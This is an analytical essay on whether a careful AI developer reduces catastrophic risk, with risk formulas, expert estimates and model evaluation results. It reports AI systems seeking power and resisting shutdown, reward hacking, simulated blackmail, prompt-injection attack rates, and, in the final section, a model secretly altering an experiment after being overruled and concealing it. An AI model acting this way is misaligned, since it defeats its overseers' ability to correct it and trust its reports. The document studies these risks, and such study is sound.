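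Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an aim can fit its training closely and still diverge from it later. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, and now it also leads them to sweeteners with no food value. The example shows that a mismatch can appear when circumstances change, but not how large it will be for an AI system, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that in advance.

### Why different aims may lead to the same conduct

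Money, computing power and time are useful for almost any project, and a system cannot finish its project if somebody switches it off. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warned that such systems would "rationally avoid" attempts to deactivate or repurpose them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. He quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

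An advanced AI system could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that an engineer, who has nothing against them, is about to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

Whether a system would actually try to take over is a further question. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that an attempt must be a rational choice from the system's perspective, which requires at least some realistic chance of success. A short calculation shows what else the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let G be how fully the system achieves its aim if it succeeds, F how fully if it fails, and S how fully if it never tries and goes on working under supervision. The attempt is worthwhile if

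p × G + (1 − p) × F > S

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

p > (S − F) ÷ (G − F)

Suppose that a failed takeover is worth 0 to the system and supervised work is worth 10. If the system's aim is modest, a successful takeover might be worth only 11, and trying would make sense only if the chance of success were more than 90 per cent. If a successful takeover is worth 1,000, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the disagreement is about how much more the system would value a takeover than supervised work.

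The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2024 that extreme power is generally little more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that seeking it has downsides. In the calculation, he thinks G is usually close to S. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to give AI open-ended goals. An open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" has no point at which more resources stop helping, unlike a closed-ended goal such as "have fun tonight", which a person can achieve by midnight. They also argue that a very capable system could take the most direct route to its goal and also seek power, just as people who drink enough water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

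Advanced AI might not maximise anything. Training may instead leave it with habits that different situations trigger, much as a driver brakes at a red light without thinking about her life goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a system able to do every kind of intellectual work would also be able to plan, and would then recognise that power is useful. They add that training selects useful habits, which might include grabbing resources.

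These replies make the step plausible but don't prove it. The two philosophers claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also accept that a misaligned system might be much less likely to attempt a takeover if it has closed-ended goals or acts from habit.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* grants that AI may become powerful and misaligned but disputes that it would subjugate or eradicate people. The essay draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, where agents that can all hurt one another often end up cooperating or avoiding one another. It is reasonable to expect the same of people and AI while they are fairly evenly matched, but much less so if one side can no longer hurt the other.

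### When the overseers fall behind

Rendall and colleagues argue that it is a fallacy to assume somebody could pull the plug on a superintelligence, because the system would have a strong incentive to prevent this and several ways to try. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They compare people trying to control it with small children trying to control an adult.

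An analogy cannot show that any particular escape would work. A system that depends on a few large data centres is easier to isolate than a computer virus. Rendall and colleagues themselves say people would have a chance to stop such a system before it reached superintelligence. Experts disagree about whether people would notice the problem in time.

People could also lose control less dramatically, by coming to depend on an AI system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), effective control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its wards for ten years. The director may still have the authority to switch it off, but doing so could kill patients if no one left on the staff can schedule operations or track drugs.

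Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, develops this step further in *Control Inversion* (November 2025). He sets five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system:

- People can understand what it is doing and why.
- They can change its goals.
- They can set limits on its behaviour that it keeps to.
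- They can override its decisions.
- They can shut it down in an emergency.

The atomic bomb met all five. Aguirre argues that a superintelligence built on the current path would not. He says that control sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are, and that the gap in speed and complexity would make control meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned. He also argues that competition pushes developers to hand over decisions before they have solid controls.

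The second reason is the most unusual because it does not depend on misalignment. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, which is more than two weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning staff then bypass her, because waiting for her approval would bring everything to a halt. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, and he found the analogy "quite persuasive" and wrote that arguments of this kind were getting harder to rebut.

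The analogy shows that the staff are under pressure to act without the executive, but they could still wait if the delay were worth it, and some decisions are important enough to make slowly. Waiting puts the company at a large disadvantage because a rival may not wait. To that extent, the danger comes from the competition as well as from the system. It is also less clear how bad the result would be if the company kept doing exactly what its executive wanted.

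Aguirre concludes from these arguments that AI will "absorb" power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, whereas a tool gives power to its user. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) presents this as a correction to the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain unprecedented power and wealth. On Aguirre's account, being first would determine only who released something uncontrollable. This directly contradicts the second premise of the careful-builder claim, that the first builder will have influence over what happens next.

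Yet he allows that developers might in principle achieve control with formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically, if they expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

Another way to block the fourth step would be to build a system that accepts correction even when it could resist, a property researchers call corrigibility. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version of it mathematically and prove that a system with it would shut down appropriately and leave people their autonomy. With this definition, developers know what to look for, but they would still need a training method that reliably produced the property in a very capable system. The first two steps explain why it is hard to confirm that a method has done so.

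### Weapons, break-ins and coups

Other dangers of AI depend on its owner, much as a bomb's do. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital's security team fix them or help an extortionist break in. The Future of Life Institute reported that in November 2025 Anthropic described what it believed was the first documented large cyberattack that AI had carried out without substantial human intervention. Human operators still chose the targets. The same model could have strengthened the targeted organisations' defences if they had been using it.

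AI could help malicious users develop chemical and biological weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that specialised AI systems can predict new, highly toxic chemicals. Two earlier studies found no significant difference between the biological attack plans of people with a language model and people with only the internet, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite 2025 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that models were becoming more useful for this purpose. A malicious user would still need laboratory skills and equipment, at least until AI can supply or replace them.

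With AI, though, "owner" can mean several kinds of people. A user can try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Somebody with permission to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) can alter its behaviour more thoroughly. A thief who steals the weights can do nearly everything the developer can, and if a company publishes its weights, so can anyone with enough computing power. A careful developer reduces this danger by controlling access, but it can't stop a less careful company from publishing a similar model a year later.

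The largest danger from an owner is that a small group uses AI to seize control of one or more countries. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to fire, officials to pass on orders and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state might replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside a developer might build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later adopts. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

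In these cases, the danger depends almost entirely on who owns the AI. A constitutional government with loyal AI soldiers might never turn them on its citizens, whereas a general planning a coup would. But a careful builder would hold the same power, which is a reason to doubt that builder too. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version* warns that an executive branch with superintelligence would be too strong for laws alone to control, and proposes also using AI to improve oversight and enforcement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping advanced AI available to many parties, and making the people in charge of AI more responsible and accountable. Distributing AI in this way protects people even if efforts to make those in charge more responsible fail.

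Fermi and Rabi objected to anyone having the hydrogen bomb. Their objection may apply more strongly to advanced AI, because a government with enough obedient AI may not need the cooperation of its own people, as one with hydrogen bombs still does.

### The better it obeys, the more its owner matters

A general planning a coup needs AI soldiers that follow his orders. If they pursue their own aims, he can't use them for the coup, and they are a problem for him and everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build their paper around this point. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Such a system may take control for itself if it is misaligned. If it is aligned, it gives whoever directs it the power to dominate everybody else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted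 with that power.

So solving alignment replaces the danger from an uncontrollable system with danger from the system's owner. The total danger may be much smaller, since a decent owner might do no harm, but it does not fall to zero.

The two philosophers first conclude that this does not follow from the meaning of alignment. A system has to be aligned with somebody, whether one person, the staff of a company or everyone. If it gave proper weight to everyone whose interests count morally, its owner could not use it to abuse any group. Such a design is possible, but few techniques favour it over the alternatives. For example, the methods that teach a model to help its users can also teach it to serve a dictator.

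In 2022, Anthropic's researchers introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a language model gives feedback on another model's answers according to written principles. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, the researchers warned that the method would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Corrigibility has a similar drawback, because a thief or a new government may be able to redirect a system that lets people correct it. A system that refused all such changes would resist the thief, but it would also resist its developers when they tried to fix a mistake.

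Alignment comes in degrees, which complicates the trade-off between the two dangers. A system might obey well enough for people to correct it and yet refuse to help with mass murder, which would be a good result. A system might also follow a terrorist's instructions once, with catastrophic consequences, and still be too unreliable for its developers to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the trade-off as a tendency that researchers have to examine technique by technique. They do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, and they think that slowing an AI race or requiring independent risk assessments would probably reduce both dangers.

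Because of this trade-off, being careful means different things at different stages. While alignment is unsolved, it means checking for unintended aims and declining to run a system that nobody can control. Once a system obeys, the owner needs to show restraint in using power, and institutions need to be able to remove an owner who doesn't. The careful-builder claim treats these two kinds of care as one, but a company with excellent engineers may still be a poor choice to hold so much power.

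### The case for looking at use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the argument for system danger rests on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned how to use them. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, and argue that people decide how much power to give it. An organisation will normally want to see AI perform reliably on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and worry that attempts to confine AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

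They object mainly to the fourth step. A related argument in the newsletter Understanding AI is that military AI will make tactical choices, much as a self-driving car decides when to brake, while generals keep choosing the targets. One reader replied that the writer assumes a limit on AI's intelligence without defending it.

The reply is fair, but the stronger challenge is to the assumption that AI systems have power only after people grant it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI had released them. People did contain the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Still, an organisation cannot rely on testing a system before trusting it if the test itself gives the system an opportunity to do harm.

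Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the third step. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals in competition with one another, which AI did not. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to share human ambitions, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power because it is useful, without desiring it for its own sake. LeCun also argues that engineers can build AI around objectives that include safety limits. If they can, the argument for danger fails at its first step, but the two sides disagree about whether this is possible.

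LeCun does see a danger in who controls AI. In 2023 he accused the heads of leading AI companies of spreading fear that would leave a few firms in control of the technology, an outcome he called a catastrophe.

If these critics are right, AI resembles the bomb more closely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, because most of its danger depends on people. But this resemblance would not necessarily support the careful-builder claim. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor all worry about leaving AI to a few developers who consider themselves responsible, which is close to what the claim recommends.

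### What the builder still decides

Builders make choices at each of the four steps, even though the steps do not specify a builder. They select the data and the measure of success. They decide whether a system gets a closed-ended task or an open-ended goal, how long it may work unsupervised, and what it can access. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that closed-ended goals make a takeover less attractive, a developer who insists on them makes a safer system than one who does not, even if both have the same scientific knowledge.

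Aguirre argues that the danger of advanced AI comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and he proposes that developers build powerful tools that don't combine all three. A system that only designs medicines, for example, could be extremely useful. But a company that follows this proposal has left the race to superintelligence, which the careful-builder claim was meant to justify joining.

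Developers might even influence how bad it is to lose control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that people could give a system values closer to their own even if they could not make it obey. It suggests that some properties that lead to good conduct may be at least as easy to train as obedience. Two companies could then both lose control of their systems, but one system might treat people tolerably while the other had terrible values.

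Advanced AI may therefore pose the same kind of danger whoever builds it, but more danger with some builders than with others. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that these differences are too small to matter. A climber who has to descend 50 metres can't reach the ground with a 20-metre rope or a 30-metre one, but if the drop turns out to be 25 metres, the longer rope saves his life. Anthropic's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios similarly differ in how far existing methods are from what control requires.

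Choices that reduce the danger also tend to make a product less attractive. Customers pay more for an assistant that works overnight without asking questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have an incentive to make AI as useful to users as possible, even when this weakens protection against misuse or misalignment.

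## How much a careful builder lowers the risk

A careful company deciding whether to join the race needs to know how much its entry would change the chance of catastrophe. That depends on how much better it is than its rivals at controlling a system, how much better an owner it would be if the system obeyed, and how likely it is to finish first. A short formula combines the three.

### The risk with and without the careful company

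Suppose a careful company has a reckless rival that will build advanced AI whatever the careful company does, and the first system to arrive decides the outcome. The two dangers are that this system escapes human control and that it obeys an owner who uses it to cause a catastrophe. We assume for now that both are equally bad.

- p is the chance that the system escapes control.
- m is the chance that its owner causes a catastrophe if it obeys.
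- w is the chance that the careful company finishes first if it enters.

The subscripts c and r stand for the careful company and the reckless rival. An owner can misuse a system only if it has not escaped, so the total risk with either builder is

p + (1 − p) × m

If the careful company stays out, the world faces the rival's total. If it enters, the world faces the careful company's total with probability w and the rival's total otherwise. Entry therefore lowers the risk by w times the difference between the two totals, which rearranges to

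reduction in risk = w × [(p_r − p_c)(1 − m_r) + (1 − p_c)(m_r − m_c)]

The first term in the square brackets is the value of skill at alignment. It multiplies the careful company's advantage in keeping control by 1 − m_r, because preventing an escape does little good if the owner then causes a catastrophe with the obedient system. The second term is the value of a better owner. It multiplies the difference between the owners by 1 − p_c, the chance that the careful company's system obeys. (Someone could divide the total between skill and ownership a little differently, but the sum would be the same.)

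### Four cases

These numbers are invented. In every case, the careful company has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first (w = 0.7). With an obedient system, the rival has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (m_r = 0.5) and the careful company has a 10 per cent chance (m_c = 0.1). The cases differ only in the chances of escape.

| Case | p_r | p_c | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it enters | Reduction |
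|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-like | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Nobody can align AI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.922 | 0.028 |
| Slight skill | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Care works | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

In the bomb-like case, where the danger comes from the owner, a better owner cuts the risk by more than half. When nobody can align AI, the same change of owner produces a reduction only a tenth as large, because nine in ten systems escape control regardless of who owns them. The company could therefore be as trustworthy as it believes and still lower the risk very little.

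With slight skill, the reduction in risk roughly doubles to 0.06. Most of it still comes from better ownership, because a decent owner makes more difference when the system obeys 15 times in 100 than when it obeys 10 times. The careful-builder claim is strongest in the last case, where the company's methods usually work and its rival's fail much more often.

Even in the bomb-like case, a careful company lowers the risk only if it is a better owner. If LeCun is right that leaving AI to a few companies would be a catastrophe, m_c may be no lower than m_r, and then the risk isn't reduced.

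A small reduction in risk can still be worth having. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, lowering its probability by 0.028 prevents more than 230 million expected deaths. A doctor should use a treatment that saves three patients in a hundred if there is nothing better. Similarly, the careful company should build even if it will probably fail. This conclusion assumes that advanced AI is unstoppable and that the company's entry has no other effects, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

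### The cost of added haste

A company that joins the race to build advanced AI may cause its competitors to speed up. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AI of human-level generality is quicker and easier for those who disregard safety. A race therefore leaves less time for work on alignment, draws money and people away from it, and tempts programmers to loosen restraints. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to debate the risks.

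Suppose that the careful company's entry raises both p_c and p_r by the same amount, h. The total risk rises by slightly less than h, because some of the extra escapes would happen to owners who were going to cause a catastrophe anyway. The cost of haste is

h × [w(1 − m_c) + (1 − w)(1 − m_r)]

With the invented numbers, the square brackets come to 0.78. If h is 0.05, haste costs 0.039, and the reduction in the slight-skill case falls from about 0.06 to about 0.02. Entry stops helping altogether when

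h = reduction in risk ÷ [w(1 − m_c) + (1 − w)(1 − m_r)]

The break-even value of h is about 0.076 in the slight-skill case. When nobody can align AI it is 0.036, so the company undoes all the good it does if its entry raises the chance of escape from 90 per cent to 93.6 per cent, a change too small for anyone to detect. In the case where care works, the break-even value is 0.41, so a company could badly misjudge its effect on the race and still do good.

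One more company may add little haste when many are already racing. But a company that is far behind also has little chance of finishing first. To reach a w of 0.7, it has to be at the frontier, releasing products that its rivals feel they must match, so w and h are likely to rise together.

Some people argue that entry could reduce haste. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for a lead, meaning time ahead of the next developer. He wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of that time to work on alignment. That would lower p_c, but the leader could just as easily use the time to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes the winner would regard safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence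 would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, which would raise m_c.

### Compared with what?

Every reduction in the table is measured against a world in which the reckless rival builds. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. But if the taxi were going to jump regardless, the passengers would want the best driver available, even one with a 90 per cent chance of crashing. The careful-builder claim likewise assumes that nobody can stop advanced AI from being built.

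It is possible to calculate how certain that has to be. Let s be the chance that nobody builds if the careful company stays out. Assume that somebody certainly builds if it enters, and that the risk is zero if nobody does. Staying out then carries a risk of (1 − s) times the rival's total, and it is the safer choice when

s > reduction in risk ÷ the rival's total risk

In the bomb-like case, the careful company should stay out only if s, the chance that nobody then builds, is above 0.56. The threshold is about 0.5 where care works and only 0.06 in the slight-skill case. When nobody can align AI, it is 0.03. Added haste would lower the threshold further.

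Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But how much one company could lower the risk by stopping also depends on whether the others would follow.

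Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

Some AI researchers want development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In an earlier survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024, 34 per cent preferred a slower global pace over the next five years, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).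 The surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed, and researchers don't decide what their employers build. Still, 3 per cent is a low threshold, and these findings make it hard to set s at zero.

A halt might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. In that case, staying out would postpone the risk, and the value of the delay would depend on how much researchers learned about alignment in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, which people would have to wait for or do without.

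### Where the formula is too simple

A careful company seems to lower the risk more if we assume that the first system decides the outcome, but a lead can be short. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. If the careful company finishes first with an obedient system, and a rival's system escapes two years later, the company has only delayed the catastrophe. To prevent it, the company would have to use its system to stop the rival or to protect everyone from the rival's AI. Stopping the rival by force might look like the takeover that a good owner is supposed to refrain from.

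The two catastrophes may not be equally bad either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a civilization can collapse without the human species dying out, because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. If an owner's catastrophe is half as bad as an escape, better ownership is worth half as much, and the reductions in the first two cases fall to 0.14 and 0.014. Someone who considers a permanent world dictatorship as bad as extinction would keep the original figures.

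The variables w and p_c are also not independent. Checking a system for unintended aims and retraining it if it fails both take time. In the case where care works, a company whose checks reduced its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.35 would lower the risk by half as much. If it skipped the checks to stay ahead, p_c would rise towards p_r.

Finally, the company makes its own estimates and judges itself to be the careful builder. Its rival may be doing the same. Both would then conclude that their entry lowers the risk, and both would add to the haste.

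### What experts estimate

No one has measured p. Researchers have published many estimates of catastrophe from AI, but the outcome, period and conditions vary from one to the next:

- Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, from September 2026, is for AI killing all humans "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his personal view and not an official figure from the company.
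- Irving wrote the same month, in a post that Nautilus quotes, that there is a "~50% chance of all dying as a result of superintelligence", mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years. He set no date for the deaths themselves.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "nobody knows how to estimate it".
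- The latest AI Impacts survey asked researchers in December 2024 for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The question had no time limit.

AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026. It had emailed 19,874 invitations to researchers who published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent responded. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, who have been publishing less there. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier.

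### Why the estimates diverge

People often conflate the different outcomes. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and it was not conditional on continued development.

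Experts give higher probabilities to less extreme outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 some event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts put a 10 per cent chance on AI causing catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years unless more safeguards are introduced. Hinton's number is similar but refers to a more extreme outcome.

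The estimate depends at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50 per cent to a version of the AI Impacts question, ten times what AI researchers had said in 2023. People who attend an evening about AI extinction are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also reworded the question to suppose that AI development continued "unimpeded". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that two expert groups, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events), also give estimates that differ roughly tenfold.

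*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different framings of similar questions produce very different results. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in an earlier round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of that question got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. The answers were therefore not a product of one version's wording, though every version still prompted people to think about something like extinction. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their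 main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. These findings are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

These figures probably reflect p more than m, because the gravest warnings are mainly about loss of control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports. But p is the chance of escape once somebody has built the system, and a figure for "within the next decade" also depends on whether anybody builds it by then. Ten per cent could mean that superintelligence is certain to arrive and has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or that it has a 20 per cent chance of arriving and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. A careful company could do far more good in the first situation than in the second.

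Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's recent successes in mathematics do not show that it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. He calls predictions that it will soon kill everyone irresponsible. If he is right, superintelligence is less likely to arrive soon, but his argument gives little reason to think that people could control it if it did.

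In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a statement closer to p, warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, gives no number from him.

The 10 per cent figure can seem better established than it is because so many people now give it. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was also 10 per cent. The middle nine-tenths of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, and does not treat their answers as independent judgments.

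Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable. No observation made before extinction could show that an estimate of a 10 per cent chance was wrong. She is right that these figures are not measurements. But a company that builds advanced AI is acting on some view of p whether or not it writes one down, and a p of zero would be no easier to test.

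### The Compton constant

In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance that they will lose control of a superintelligence before they release one. He and three students named this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who supposedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived copy of the Guardian's report, gives their definition as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which is p in the formula.

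Tegmark said, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." PC Gamer reports that his own calculation came to 90 per cent, and that he wants several companies to agree on a standard method so that their results create political pressure for safety measures.

Unlike the physicists behind LA-602, AI researchers mostly cannot tell whether an error would make their result too high or too low. They have begun to model one part of the problem, whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates success rates between 9 and 52 per cent in four test games, with lower rates for stronger systems. A risk estimate for a real superintelligence would require extrapolating far beyond such games, and it would come from a company with a strong commercial reason to prefer a low number.

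Even a rough figure, published with its reasoning, would give outsiders something to check. A company that published a p_c of 0.9 would be conceding that its good intentions could hardly matter. If it published 0.1, it would have to explain which of its methods justified so much confidence. To support the careful-builder claim, the company would also need to estimate p_r and h, since a p_c of 0.1 doesn't show special skill if the rival's figure is also 0.1.

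## Whether careful developers build systems that obey

A careful company lowers the chance that advanced AI escapes control only if its systems are easier to control than its rivals'. People can check this for the models that companies offer today by giving them all the same tests. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the only evidence about one comes from weaker systems. A company could come first in every current test and still have no way to align a superintelligence.

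### How the companies' models compare

The newest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models. It measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a task's scoring to get a high score without doing the work, as the boat did when it circled for bonus points. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1 per cent. Models from these two companies took the top seven places, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

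Differences this large suggest that some developers' methods work much better than others', at least against this fault. The differences fit less well with Anthropic's own case for joining the race. Coxon's former colleagues expect no other company to behave responsibly, but OpenAI's best model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's.

Google's poor result depends on the test and on the model. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3 per cent) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5 per cent), and most often against an open-weight model from Nvidia, one whose weights anyone can download (94.3 per cent). Gemini 3.8 Flash is a smaller model built for speed, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship does not compare the two companies' best models.

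Open-weight models also did badly in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how 20 models act when a task carries a risk. They took unsafe actions in 36.5 to 52.0 per cent of cases, compared with 16.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest rate. The leading companies' models acted unsafely in only 5.4 to 7.4 per cent of cases when there was a safe way to do the task, but in 26.8 to 40.0 per cent when there was not.

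Tests from 2025 had already shown that one can infer little about a particular model from the company that built it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into simulated situations where the model could achieve its goal only by doing something harmful. Models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. At least one model from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do such things, although the researchers knew of no case outside simulations at the time.

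In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models, so the results describe the models more than the finished products. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. The other three OpenAI models behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, especially by helping with harmful requests.

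Later that year Anthropic scored 13 models for misaligned behaviour using Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tests another in invented situations. Scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the lowest, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o was among the highest. This gap between two models from the same company suggests that a model's age and the methods available when it was made can matter as much as who made it.

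### Disobeying, and obeying too readily

A model can fail by defying the people it works for or by helping them do wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for both kinds of failure.

One of their scenarios is set at a fictional AI laboratory, where the model under test works as a research agent. It has objected to an experiment on another AI model, but its managers have overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment while presenting it as normal. In one of these runs, it admitted what it had done only after the project leader asked direct questions.

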